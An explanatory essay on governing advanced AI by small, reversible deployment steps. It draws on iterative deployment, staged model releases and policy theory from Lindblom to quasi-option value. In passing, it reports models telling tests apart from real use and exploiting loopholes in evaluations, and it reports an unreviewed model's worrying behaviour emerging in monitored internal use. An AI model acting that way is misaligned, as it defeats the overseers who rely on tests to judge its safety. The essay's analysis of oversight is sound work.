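# Small reversible steps from a safe baseline as a strategy for governing advanced AI

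## What does it mean to develop AI in small steps from a safe baseline?

Developing AI in small steps from a safe baseline means starting with a set of AI systems, uses and safeguards for which there is good evidence that serious harm is unlikely. Developers then change this baseline a little at a time, watch what each change does, and go back if harm appears. A step might introduce a stronger model, widen access to an existing one, or let a model do more without a person approving each action. A step is reversible if people can undo it with acceptable effort and disruption, and if any harm it caused in the meantime is small or repairable.

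In 1959, the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making public policy through small changes. Among AI companies, the best-known form of this approach is iterative deployment, which OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes as a principle of learning from the current system how to make the next one safe.

Suppose a developer has one model in public use, has had little trouble with it, and has just trained a stronger one. A few employees use the new model for their own work while colleagues monitor what it does. If they find no problems, the developer opens it to trusted partners, such as security firms, and weeks or months later to the public. If a problem appears at any stage, the developer withdraws the new model and its users return to the old one.

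### From training to release

The new model in this example is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

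Deployment means putting the system to use, including inside the company. The employees in the example are therefore already part of a deployment, even if the public doesn't know the model exists. Evaluations are systematic tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how easily someone could misuse it. Developers run them before and after deployment.

Modern models have many safeguards against harm. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers for the company's new flagship model. Training makes the model refuse prohibited requests for help with cyberattacks. Separate programs check its output as it appears and, in risky cases, pause it while a larger model reviews the conversation. Flagged activity can lead to a review of the user's whole account.

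A developer can give outsiders no access to a model, or progressively more: use through a chat application, then a connection that lets their own software send it requests, then permission to adapt it by further training. In all these cases the developer still controls access and can withdraw it. An open-weight release gives up that control, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download the model, run it and alter it.

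Some real releases have followed a similar course to the example. In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Before letting employees use it widely as an agent, which carries out long tasks on its own, the company put it through a new 24-hour review of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use. Limiting the model to a small, monitored group served the strategy's purpose, because it exposed problems the review had missed. But the review had cleared the model for that group, so even the smallest step carried a risk that nobody had measured.

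Anthropic then gave the model to selected security partners, who could patch the flaws it found, and did not release it to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that selling it openly would have given attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Lifting a safeguard also counts as a step, even when the underlying model stays the same.

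*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter, engineering form of the procedure for AI agents that generate changes to themselves. The operators freeze each proposed change, called a candidate, so that it stays the same while they test it. If it passes the statistical and governance checks, it enters a "canary" trial, where it runs with limits on, for example, the number of users, the tools it can call and the time it has. A candidate that meets criteria fixed before the trial becomes the permanent configuration. If it fails, the operators restore the old configuration. They also record how much exposure the candidate had, which alerts it set off and why they rolled it back. Few decisions about releasing a frontier model are this tidy, but they involve the same parts.

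### Steps in systems and steps in rules

The rules governing AI systems can also change in steps. A government might begin by requiring developers to publish their safety practices, study what they publish, and only later make particular tests or safeguards compulsory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for roughly this order in early 2026. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this approach is too slow on Amodei's own timetable. Almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the passage of SB 53, California's fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. By November 2026, the proposals had expanded. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include testing and auditing, outside evaluators working within the companies,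 and limits on the speed of development.

Small steps in developing AI are easy to confuse with small steps in regulating it, but an argument for one does not necessarily apply to the other. Developers could take small, careful steps under a single comprehensive statute, or large ones under rules that legislators amend every year. The two kinds of step also differ in how hard they are to reverse. A company can take a hosted model offline in a day, whereas a legislature may need years to pass a law and then find it hard to repeal.

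One release in June 2026 was a small step in both access to an AI system and regulation. President Trump had signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, but officials had not yet worked out the details. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that OpenAI then restricted GPT‑5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to customers whom the administration had approved. This was an ordinary narrow first stage for the system, with general release to follow within weeks, but it was also a first trial of government vetting. OpenAI was content to limit access at first but wary of the new regulation, and made clear that it did not want the arrangement to become permanent.

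### Five conditions

The strategy works only if five things hold:

1. The baseline is in fact safe.
2. Each step adds little risk.
3. Harm shows before the next step.
4. People can undo the step.
5. Someone is able and willing to stop.

In the running example, the baseline is the older model, in public use with its safeguards. A year without reported harm is some evidence that it is safe, though harms that nobody has looked for would also go unreported. More formal evidence would come from a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast. The question matters a great deal because returning to the older model would not help if that model had been dangerous all along.

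The number of people a step reaches is not a reliable measure of how much risk it adds. A handful of employees running an agent with internet access may create more danger than a million people asking a chatbot for recipes. Capability tests can help developers estimate the risk, but only to a degree. When OpenAI tested GPT‑5.6 Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its highest threshold for cyber risk. It also conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. OpenAI gave this as one reason for releasing the model in phases, so the staged release was partly a response to not knowing how large the step was.

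Whether harm shows in time depends on the feedback delay, which is the time between taking a step and learning whether it did harm. The developer should wait at least that long before going further. The delay varies with the kind of misuse. Someone who tricks a chatbot into saying something offensive will probably post it the same day, while someone who uses it to plan an attack will keep quiet until the attack. Evaluations are supposed to shorten the wait by finding problems in advance, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after deployment.

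A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but this only partly undoes the step of releasing it. In June 2026, Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, O'Brien reports, the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. But an agent may have sent money or deleted a customer's files before it was withdrawn, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* notes that restoring an old configuration does not reverse irreversible effects in the outside world.

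A model cannot be fully withdrawn once its weights are public, because platforms can delete their own copies but not the ones people have already stored. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that many existing safety procedures are designed for developers who can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release, and that publishing the weights removes this control. Their framework, which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped write, therefore calls for more cautious thresholds in the tests before release.

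Somebody must also have the power to call a stop and be willing to use it. Amodei writes of developers being "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The "or required" matters because a company that stops gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. Several companies have written stopping points into their own safety frameworks. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's framework provides for halting further development at its highest risk level until safeguards meet a set standard, and Meta's provides for stopping development altogether at its top level. Most such commitments are voluntary, and outsiders have so far had limited ability to check whether companies keep them. In the Fable and Mythos case, the government gave the order.

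The conditions can partly substitute for one another. A developer who expects harm to surface slowly can wait longer between steps, and one who cannot undo a step can test more thoroughly before taking it. But waiting longer does not help if nobody will act on what it reveals. We cannot take any of the five conditions for granted in AI, and the questions that follow are about whether each one holds.

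### A halt, a full release, a master plan

Unlike a halt to development, the small-steps strategy treats stopping as one possible response to evidence, and development resumes if the evidence improves. In an earlier statement, OpenAI called a permanent stop neither possible nor desirable, and proposed deploying weaker systems first so that society faces fewer situations with only one chance to get things right. Amodei likewise calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, but wants development to go more slowly. Anthropic has acted on this to some extent. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. The delay fits the strategy well because no incident forced it, and it postponed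 a step until the conditions for taking it were better. People who want a real halt usually doubt that one of the five conditions can be met. For instance, they think that the next step may be too large, or that nobody will be able to reverse it.

Developers can also learn from experience by releasing a model to everyone and repairing it afterwards, as companies do with much ordinary software. The small-steps strategy includes repairs too; OpenAI has a process for fixing newly discovered ways around its safeguards. The difference is how many people can exploit a flaw before it is fixed. If only a few dozen partners have access, and the developer knows them by name, that number may be zero. After a public release, anyone who reads about the flaw online may be able to exploit it, and with open weights the fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

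Planning everything in advance means settling the goals, comparing the main options and adopting a whole design, for example for which AI systems should exist in twenty years and who should control them. Someone moving in small steps can leave those questions open and ask only whether the next configuration is acceptable. They still need to decide in advance what would count as failure, because a developer who waits until partners are paying for access will be tempted to decide that nothing has failed. Many company frameworks deal with this through if-then commitments. For example, if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, the developer must add stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

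## Why prefer small changes to a comprehensive plan, and when is that a mistake?

People debated whether to make small changes or comprehensive plans long before modern AI, first over housing, budgets and price controls, and later over pesticides and nuclear power. Supporters of incrementalism wanted to change existing policy in small successive steps and judge each step by its results, while supporters of comprehensive planning wanted to settle the whole design in advance.

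### Root and branch

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, imagines an official who has to make policy on inflation. The official could start by listing every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and deciding how much of one is worth how much of another. They would then list every possible policy, from strict central control to a completely free market, use economic theory to predict the results of each, and choose the one that served the values best. Lindblom calls this the root method because it starts again from the fundamentals every time.

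In the branch method, the official starts from the current policy. They might aim simply to keep prices level, with one or two other goals in mind, and ignore most other values for the moment. They would compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, pick one, and expect to repeat the exercise before long. Lindblom also called this "successive limited comparisons". The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* reproduces the list in which Lindblom contrasted the two methods. In simpler words, it runs:

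| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Settle them before looking at policies | Choose goals and policies together |
| Means and ends | Fix the ends, then look for the means | The two are hard to separate, so this procedure is of limited use |
| Sign of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen ends | People agree on it, even if their reasons differ |
| Analysis | Covers every important factor | Leaves out many outcomes, options and values |
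| Theory | Does much of the work | Comparison with recent experience replaces most of it |

Lindblom illustrated the first point with an official who must move tenants out of condemned buildings. The official wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants decent homes, and avoid friction with the neighbourhoods that receive them. They could not sensibly say, in the abstract, whether speed matters more than good housing. But they could choose between a plan that is a month faster and one that offers slightly better flats, and in choosing they would find out what they value.

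The third point matters when people disagree about goals. Liberals and conservatives in the US Congress could both support extending old-age insurance, the liberals because they wanted a stronger welfare system and the conservatives because it would weaken unions' demands for private pensions. If they had needed to agree on goals first, they might never have agreed on the extension.

Lindblom argued that policymakers can tolerate leaving out important outcomes because almost every interest has a watchdog. An agency that forgets about farmers will soon hear from them, or from another agency that looks after them, and will adjust its policy. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later appraisal of the theory, quotes Lindblom's claim that this bargaining often takes fuller account of society's values than any attempt at comprehensive analysis. But the argument depends on the watchdogs, and people cannot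 complain about a harm they don't know about. The public is in that position when a developer uses a powerful model internally without announcing it.

Lindblom expected every policy to go partly wrong, and thought that small changes prevent serious, lasting mistakes in four ways. Officials know something about the effects of the next step because they have already taken similar ones. They avoid large jumps towards a final goal, which would require predictions that nobody can make. Each step tests the predictions behind the one before. Officials can usually correct an error quickly because decisions come close together. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment relies on much the same claims.

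Lindblom admitted from the outset that officials who consider only policies close to the current one may miss an excellent policy because no series of small steps leads to it.

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, gave further reasons to doubt the root method. They called most social policy problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science. Nobody can state a wicked problem definitively, and a society with many different values has no undisputed public good to measure solutions against. This half of Lindblom's argument rests mainly on the limits of individual thinking and the effect of conflicting preferences on policy. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, found that the evidence for both had grown stronger since 1959.

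### Learning from one change at a time

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper had already used the logic of experiments to defend small changes, contrasting "piecemeal social engineering" with the "Utopian" kind. A government that introduces unemployment insurance can compare the results with what it expected, but rebuilding a whole society changes so many things at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result.

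Popper added two political arguments. First, people agree more easily that hunger or disease is an urgent evil than on what the ideal society is. Second, carrying out a total plan requires strong central power for many years, and the planners will be tempted to silence complaints even though these are their best evidence that the plan is failing.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argues that even a reform as large as a constitutional one can count as piecemeal if the reformers can trace its effects. By this standard, a developer who changed a model, its safeguards and its customers in the same week would have taken a bad step, even if each change was minor.

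In *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke developed the branch method into a fuller strategy, which they called disjointed incrementalism. It is disjointed because many people and agencies work on different parts of a problem and nobody coordinates them. These decision-makers consider a limited range of options and consequences, adjust their goals to what looks achievable, and redefine the problem as they learn more. They return to the problem repeatedly and try to relieve specific ills instead of pursuing an ideal state.

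Braybrooke and Lindblom sorted decisions by how large a change they involve and how well the people making them understand it. Comprehensive analysis can work for well-understood changes, such as routine administrative and technical decisions. Disjointed incrementalism suits small, poorly understood changes, which include most political decisions. Braybrooke and Lindblom had no established method to offer for large, poorly understood changes, such as wars, revolutions and crises. Much of the disagreement about AI is about whether the next frontier model is a small, poorly understood change or a large one.

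Some simple geometry shows why small changes are a good bet when nobody knows the right direction. Suppose that a policy has two settings, so that we can draw every possible policy as a point on a map, and that policies improve steadily as they get closer to some unknown best point. The current policy is at distance *d* from that point. If we make a change of length *s* in a random direction, the probability that it is an improvement is

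P = (1/π) × arccos(*s* / 2*d*), for *s* no greater than 2*d*.

The chance that a random change helps is almost one half for a very small change and one third for a change as long as the distance to the best point (*s* = *d*). It is zero for a change twice that long, because even a step in exactly the right direction lands just as far away on the other side. With more settings, the chance falls faster as the step grows. The geneticist Ronald Fisher used this reasoning in 1930 to explain why small mutations are more likely to be useful than large ones.

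In the calculation, a tiny change may have an even chance of helping, but it doesn't help much. The case for small steps also assumes that the map is smooth, with no cliffs and only one peak. Most of the critics denied that real policies are like this.

### When small steps fail

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). Dror accepted that small changes often work, but only under three conditions: (1) existing policies are broadly satisfactory, so that a small improvement is enough, (2) the problems stay much the same over time, and (3) so do the means of dealing with them. Without the continuity that the last two conditions require, small changes can be inadequate, as when an army improves its cavalry a little every year and is unprepared for tanks.

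Dror's deeper worry was that officials already have plenty of reasons to avoid change, and a respected theory in favour of small changes would give them another. He thought Lindblom's reservations were too weak to prevent this.

Dror's first condition is a problem for a strategy that relies on a safe baseline, because it makes the case for small changes depend on the present situation being good. If the situation is already dangerous, small changes only prolong the danger, and the argument for a large change is better. Two people can therefore disagree about small steps in AI simply because they disagree about how safe current systems are.

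Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, objected in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967) that earlier, larger decisions usually set the limits for small ones. American defence spending roughly doubled as a share of national income at the start of the Korean War, then varied only a little around the new level for years. Someone who studied only those later years would conclude that budgets change in small steps, and would miss the decision that mattered most. Without larger decisions to guide them, Etzioni argued, small ones can amount to drift or lead back to where they started. He also doubted the watchdogs, because bargaining among organised groups favours the powerful and neglects people who have no organisation.

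Etzioni's remedy, mixed scanning, combined the two methods. He compared it to a weather satellite with two cameras, a wide-angle one that covers the whole sky in little detail and another that examines the areas where the first has picked up something suspicious. Decision-makers should likewise look over the main options roughly, discard those with a crippling defect, and study the rest closely. After this fundamental decision, they can proceed in small steps. In *The Active Society* (1968), Etzioni advised them to put the costly and hard-to-reverse steps late in the sequence, when they have learned more. Mixed scanning avoids the impossible demands of the root method, but it doesn't specify how often to repeat the broad survey, which can still miss a danger that looks unimportant from far away.

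Some policies work only on a large scale. Paul Schulman's *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975) used the American programme to land people on the Moon as its main example. Such a policy needs a minimum amount of money, staff and political commitment before it achieves anything, so half the money doesn't produce half the benefit. Schulman argued that the policy is also unstable after it passes that minimum, and tends either to grow or to decay. If a government tries it on a small scale first, the trial will fail and mislead the government about whether the full policy would work.

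Schulman's argument applies more to small changes in rules than to small changes in AI systems. Developers can nearly always give fewer people access to a model. But an inspection scheme with too few inspectors may catch nobody, and a treaty that limits training in some countries may only move it to others.

Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner's *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking At All* (1979) makes the most damaging criticism of small steps, because it disputes the claim that they teach us what we need to know. Small steps are informative only if small causes have small, visible and reasonably prompt effects, which is not the case when there are thresholds or delays.

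Small steps can fail to reveal a threshold below which an activity does no harm and above which it does great harm. Someone who increases the activity gradually will see no harm until they cross the threshold, and ten harmless steps are just as consistent with a threshold at the eleventh as with no threshold at all. Smaller steps do limit how far they overshoot it, which helps if the harm starts low and rises from there, but not if it is large as soon as they cross. Going back below the threshold may not undo the harm either. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser runs into it, then quickly turn murky, and it may stay murky even after the fertiliser falls back to its earlier level.

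A small step can also fail to show a benefit that appears only above a threshold. Vaccinating a tenth of a population will protect many of the people vaccinated, but it probably won't stop an epidemic. Officials who judge the campaign by whether the epidemic stops may abandon a policy that would have worked on a larger scale.

Delayed evidence causes a different problem, because developers keep taking steps before it arrives. If a harm takes a year to surface and a developer takes a step every two months, the developer will have taken six more steps by the time anyone learns that the first was harmful. The developer would then have to undo all seven steps or work out which one caused the harm. The problem is worse if each step is riskier than the last.

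People who watch the results of a change can still miss its harms if the benefits appear decades earlier, as happened with early insecticides. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) recounts that people suspected inorganic insecticides would damage the soil almost as soon as farmers adopted them in the 1860s. A few early tests supported this suspicion, but reassuring tests got more publicity, and farmers could see that their usable harvests had increased. By the 1920s, some orchard soils contained 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural amount, and newly planted trees struggled to survive.

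The effects of small steps are also harder to detect, a drawback their supporters seldom mention. Detecting an effect half as large against the same background noise takes about four times as many observations. Someone who halves the size of each step to be careful may therefore have to watch each one for much longer, or go ahead on evidence too weak to show whether it did harm.

Rittel and Webber rejected comprehensive planning, but they also criticised small steps. For many wicked problems, every attempt has effects that are hard to undo. For example, a city cannot easily remove a motorway it has built to see how it works. They also thought a successful small step can make a larger problem harder to solve. If an office computerises a bad procedure, the procedure will cost less to run, but the office will be harder to reorganise afterwards.

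In *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, Lustick (1980) generalised objections of this sort. Organisation theorists had recommended small steps and decentralised decisions as the rational answer to complexity. Lustick proposed four conditions under which this advice becomes less useful, and argued that they were already implicit in Lindblom's own logic. These conditions would explain why relatively centralised, planned organisations develop in some complex settings. So before citing AI's complexity as a reason to move in small steps, we need to know whether small steps can handle that kind of complexity.

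### Lindblom's reply

In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom answered critics of the original article twenty years after it appeared, partly by distinguishing small political steps from limited analysis. A government can think broadly about an issue and still act in small steps, or make a huge reform with hardly any thought. Lindblom now recommended some broad, speculative thinking about distant possibilities alongside studying the next step. But nobody can complete the analysis of a complex problem, so analysts should choose deliberately what to leave out instead of pretending to cover everything.

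Lindblom also answered the charge of inertia, arguing that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional large one because small changes provoke less opposition and can pass quickly. A tax raised by 5 per cent every year will be 63 per cent higher after ten years, whereas a single 40 per cent increase would attract far more opposition and might never pass. If American politics was failing to deal with its problems, he said, the fault lay largely with the many groups that could veto any change, large or small.

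*Lindblom's lament*, a later essay on the status quo, partly supports this defence. It points out that Lindblom spent very little time on the option of doing nothing, although incrementalism implies at least some change. Critics may often have blamed small steps for failures caused by doing nothing.

The reply about speed convincingly answers Dror, but not Goodin and Waldner. Small steps add up quickly only if people take them often, but learning from each step requires waiting for its effects. A government or company that takes small steps in quick succession may therefore end up with a drastic, untested change, which is what incrementalists wanted to avoid. People sometimes praise small steps in AI governance for being both fast and safe, but these merits conflict.

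Jonathan Bendor's *A Model of Muddling Through* (1995) turned Lindblom's ideas into mathematics. Its closest counterpart to small steps is local search, which means looking for improvements only among options near the current one. Local search works well on a smooth map with one peak, where height represents how good an option is. A searcher who keeps every improvement and rejects everything else will end up near the top. On a map with several peaks, the same searcher climbs the nearest one and stays there, even if a much higher one is across the valley, because every path to it begins by going down. Lindblom admitted this drawback in 1959. The same rule helps with safety by keeping the searcher out of the valleys, but only if they can tell that a step leads downwards before they have gone too far.

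Trying repeatedly is a separate advantage that doesn't require small steps. If each independent attempt has a one in four chance of finding an improvement, five attempts have about a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the steps are large or small. But this advantage assumes that a failed attempt does little harm and that the searcher can return to the starting point. If some attempts could be dangerous, making more of them increases the risk.

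Bendor wrote in 1995 that incrementalism had faded away, but later called that verdict badly mistaken. The complete strategy has almost disappeared from public administration, but Bendor found its main parts (local search, repeated adaptation and the use of many minds) flourishing in computer science and operations research. They are now often combined with optimisation, a technique once associated with comprehensive planning. The comprehensive ("root") and incremental ("branch") methods have therefore proved compatible in practice.

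### Small steps with dangerous technologies

Lindblom wrote mainly about taxes, budgets and welfare, where a mistake is usually a nuisance. New technologies are harder to govern because of what the British scholar David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), called the dilemma of control. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the core of his argument. Early in a technology's life, society could easily change it, but nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so embedded in the economy and ordinary life that it is extremely difficult to control.

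*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a conflict between the conditions for knowing a technology's effects and the conditions for controlling it. The effects become evident only when people build the technology into products, use it on a large scale and come to depend on it, which also makes it hard to change. Small steps don't remove this dilemma, because a deployment small enough to reverse easily may be too small to show the effects that matter.

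Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct, because he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage in the meantime. A decision can fail any of these conditions. For example, a company may be able to switch off a product in an afternoon but need ten years to discover that it should.

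In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge listed features that make a technology hard to correct: a long construction time, large units, heavy capital investment and a need for its own infrastructure. Nuclear power had all of these. Training frontier models has at least some of them, although withdrawing a finished model from a company's own servers is much easier than closing a power station. An easily corrected technology may be less useful than its rivals, so a society that always chose the flexible option would sometimes give up substantial benefits for flexibility it never used.

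Morone and Woodhouse, who had studied actual regulators, were more hopeful. At first they suspected that the United States had bungled the control of dangerous technologies. They had reasons to expect ordinary trial and error to fail in this area. An error might affect billions of people, the damage might last for centuries, and evidence might come too late. Persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to accumulate. There were also too many hazards to watch, with more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use. Yet they found no catastrophe in the American record, and the process regulators had used for toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect was more intelligent than they had expected.

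Regulators can combine precautions with trial and error in a single procedure. They first protect against the possible hazard, assuming something closer to the worst case than to the likely one. They then reduce their uncertainty by testing and by monitoring experience, giving priority to the most important risks. As they learn more, they tighten the precautions if the danger looks greater than they feared and relax them if it looks smaller. They still learn from errors, but the initial precautions limit the damage those errors can do.

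Regulation of research on recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genetic material from one organism into another, came closest to the ideal. In the mid-1970s many people feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. Regulators prohibited the riskiest experiments and graded the rest by risk, requiring stronger containment for the more dangerous ones. Researchers then deliberately tried to produce the worst cases under controlled conditions, concentrating on the strain of bacteria that most laboratories used. When these tests and thousands of ordinary experiments revealed no harm, regulators relaxed the initially tight rules in small steps. Early pesticide users, by contrast, began without restrictions and added them after people fell ill.

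Morone and Woodhouse point out that genetic engineering was the easiest of their five cases because scientists could both contain the hazard and test it. Nuclear engineers could not do the same, although they learned a good deal from small experiments. In the early 1950s, for example, they let the water in small reactors boil, which people had feared would make a reactor unstable. But a meltdown can follow many different courses, so even several deliberate meltdowns would probably have settled little. For the ozone layer and the climate, no realistic test was possible. The procedure is therefore less helpful for hazards that are harder to reproduce on a small scale, which are also the hazards for which trial and error is most dangerous.

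The clean American record is weaker evidence than it looks. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that it may partly reflect luck, harms that have not yet appeared, and an ecosystem that had so far been unusually resilient. They also left out military technology and all deliberate harm, but deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI. Unlike a chemical, a person trying to cause harm looks for gaps in the precautions.

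The United States and a few other countries banned most aerosol sprays containing fluorocarbons based on a scientific theory that they harmed the ozone layer, before anyone had direct evidence. Morone and Woodhouse approved of the ban, but reported that other uses continued, partly because the risk had come to seem smaller. In 1985, British scientists announced that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The standard models had not predicted this, and the chemicals responsible stay in the atmosphere for decades. Regulators had adjusted their precautions to the evidence, as the procedure recommends, but the evidence had made the risk look smaller than it was.

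### The conditions both sides accept

Incrementalists and their critics still disagree about how many real problems suit small steps. They disagree much less about what small steps need in order to work, because most of the objections concern assumptions behind Lindblom's four reasons.

| Lindblom's reason for small steps | What has to be true | A case where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps teach us about the next one | The problem and the means of dealing with it stay similar | New weapons make old experience useless |
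| Nobody has to make a great leap | The present situation is tolerable, and partial measures do some good | A Moon programme with half the money |
| Each step tests the last prediction | Effects appear on a small scale and before the next step, and people can trace them to a cause | Arsenic builds up in orchard soil for decades |
| People can correct errors quickly | The damage is limited and repairable, and somebody has both the motive and the power to act | Ozone-destroying chemicals stay in the air |

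Governments and companies can create some of these conditions. They can wait longer between steps, change one thing at a time, contain the early trials, and assign someone to watch for harm to people who cannot speak up for themselves. Legislators can also choose how much to decide at once. The European Union's single large AI act relies more on what a legislature can know in advance than Britain's gradual approach does.

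Small steps don't make harm gradual if it begins abruptly at a threshold, and they don't reveal whether a threshold lies ahead. To find out, incrementalists need a theory of how the harm arises, or a test that goes further than they intend to go in practice, as the genetic engineers' worst-case experiments did. Incrementalists hoped to manage with less theory, but they need more of it as the possible harm from the next step grows.

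## How much is it worth to keep the option of going back?

Lindblom favoured small steps partly because officials can correct them. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher found a way to put a number on this advantage in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, as did Claude Henry, working separately. They studied the choice between developing a piece of wild land and preserving it when its value as wild land is still uncertain and development cannot be undone.

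An official who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving land will be too quick to develop it. The comparison leaves out the value of being able to develop preserved land later, after learning more. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. When people expect to learn more, they have a reason to avoid choices they cannot undo, which economists call the "irreversibility effect."

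### Deriving quasi-option value

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out the argument in *Option Value*, using a clearer notation that Hanemann had introduced. There are two periods, and in each the land is either wild (0) or developed (1). The official knows B₁, the benefit in the first period. B₂, the benefit in the second, depends on an unknown fact θ, such as whether a plant on the land has medical uses. E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.

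If the official develops now, the land stays developed, and the expected value is

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

If the official preserves the land now but learns nothing before the second period, they will then choose whichever option is better on average:

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

If they preserve it now and learn θ before the second period, they can choose the better option in each case:

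V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes, given that the official has preserved the land:

QOV = V̂(0) − V*(0).

The value of learning θ can't be negative, because an official who knows θ can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it. Learning adds nothing to V(1), the value of developing the land, because an official who has already developed it has no choice left to improve. The prospect of learning therefore strengthens only the case for preservation.

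Fisher and Hanemann illustrated this with a wild relative of corn from a remote mountain range in Mexico. The plant grows back every year and resists several major corn viruses, so breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop. Using partly invented figures, they estimated the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at $0.76 billion. Quasi-option value was still $328 million. Immediate development would be justified only if it brought at least that much more than preservation in the first period, whereas an official who ignored the chance to learn more would develop for any first-period gain.

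Botanists discovered the plant by searching for it, and they can study it without ploughing up its habitat. This fits an assumption that Fisher and Hanemann's derivation depends on, that the official learns the same amount whether or not anyone develops the land. The assumption is less safe for AI, because some harms may be discovered only through use.

### A technology that may be harmful

Suppose a new technology can be used for two periods. It has an 80 per cent chance of being benign, in which case it yields 10 per period, and a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it loses 30 per period. A gain or loss counts the same in either period, and anyone who adopts the technology in the first period must keep using it in the second.

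- Adopting now is worth 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 4.
- Waiting one period, learning the truth and adopting only if the technology is benign is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- Waiting one period without learning anything, and then adopting, is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

Quasi-option value is 8 − 2 = 6. This is the expected loss that learning avoids, a 20 per cent chance of losing 30. Waiting to learn is worth 8, twice as much as adopting now. A conventional calculation would lead to adoption now, because it compares that choice only with never adopting, which is worth nothing.

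Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, interprets quasi-option value as a tax on adopting immediately. An official who ignores what could be learned by waiting thinks adopting now is better by 2. A tax of 6 would make waiting look better by 4, which is its true advantage.

With these payoffs, the conventional calculation favours adoption whenever the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. Someone who expects to learn the truth by waiting should adopt immediately only if that chance is below about 14 per cent. Between those figures, someone who ignores the prospect of learning will adopt immediately when it would be better to wait.

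Now suppose adopters can go back. They adopt in the first period, learn by the end of it whether the technology is harmful, and abandon it if it is. This is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10, which is 2 more than waiting and 6 more than irreversible adoption, so the option of going back is worth 6 in this example. If abandoning a harmful technology reduces the payoff by *c*, reversible adoption is worth 10 − 0.2*c*, which beats waiting if *c* is less than 10.

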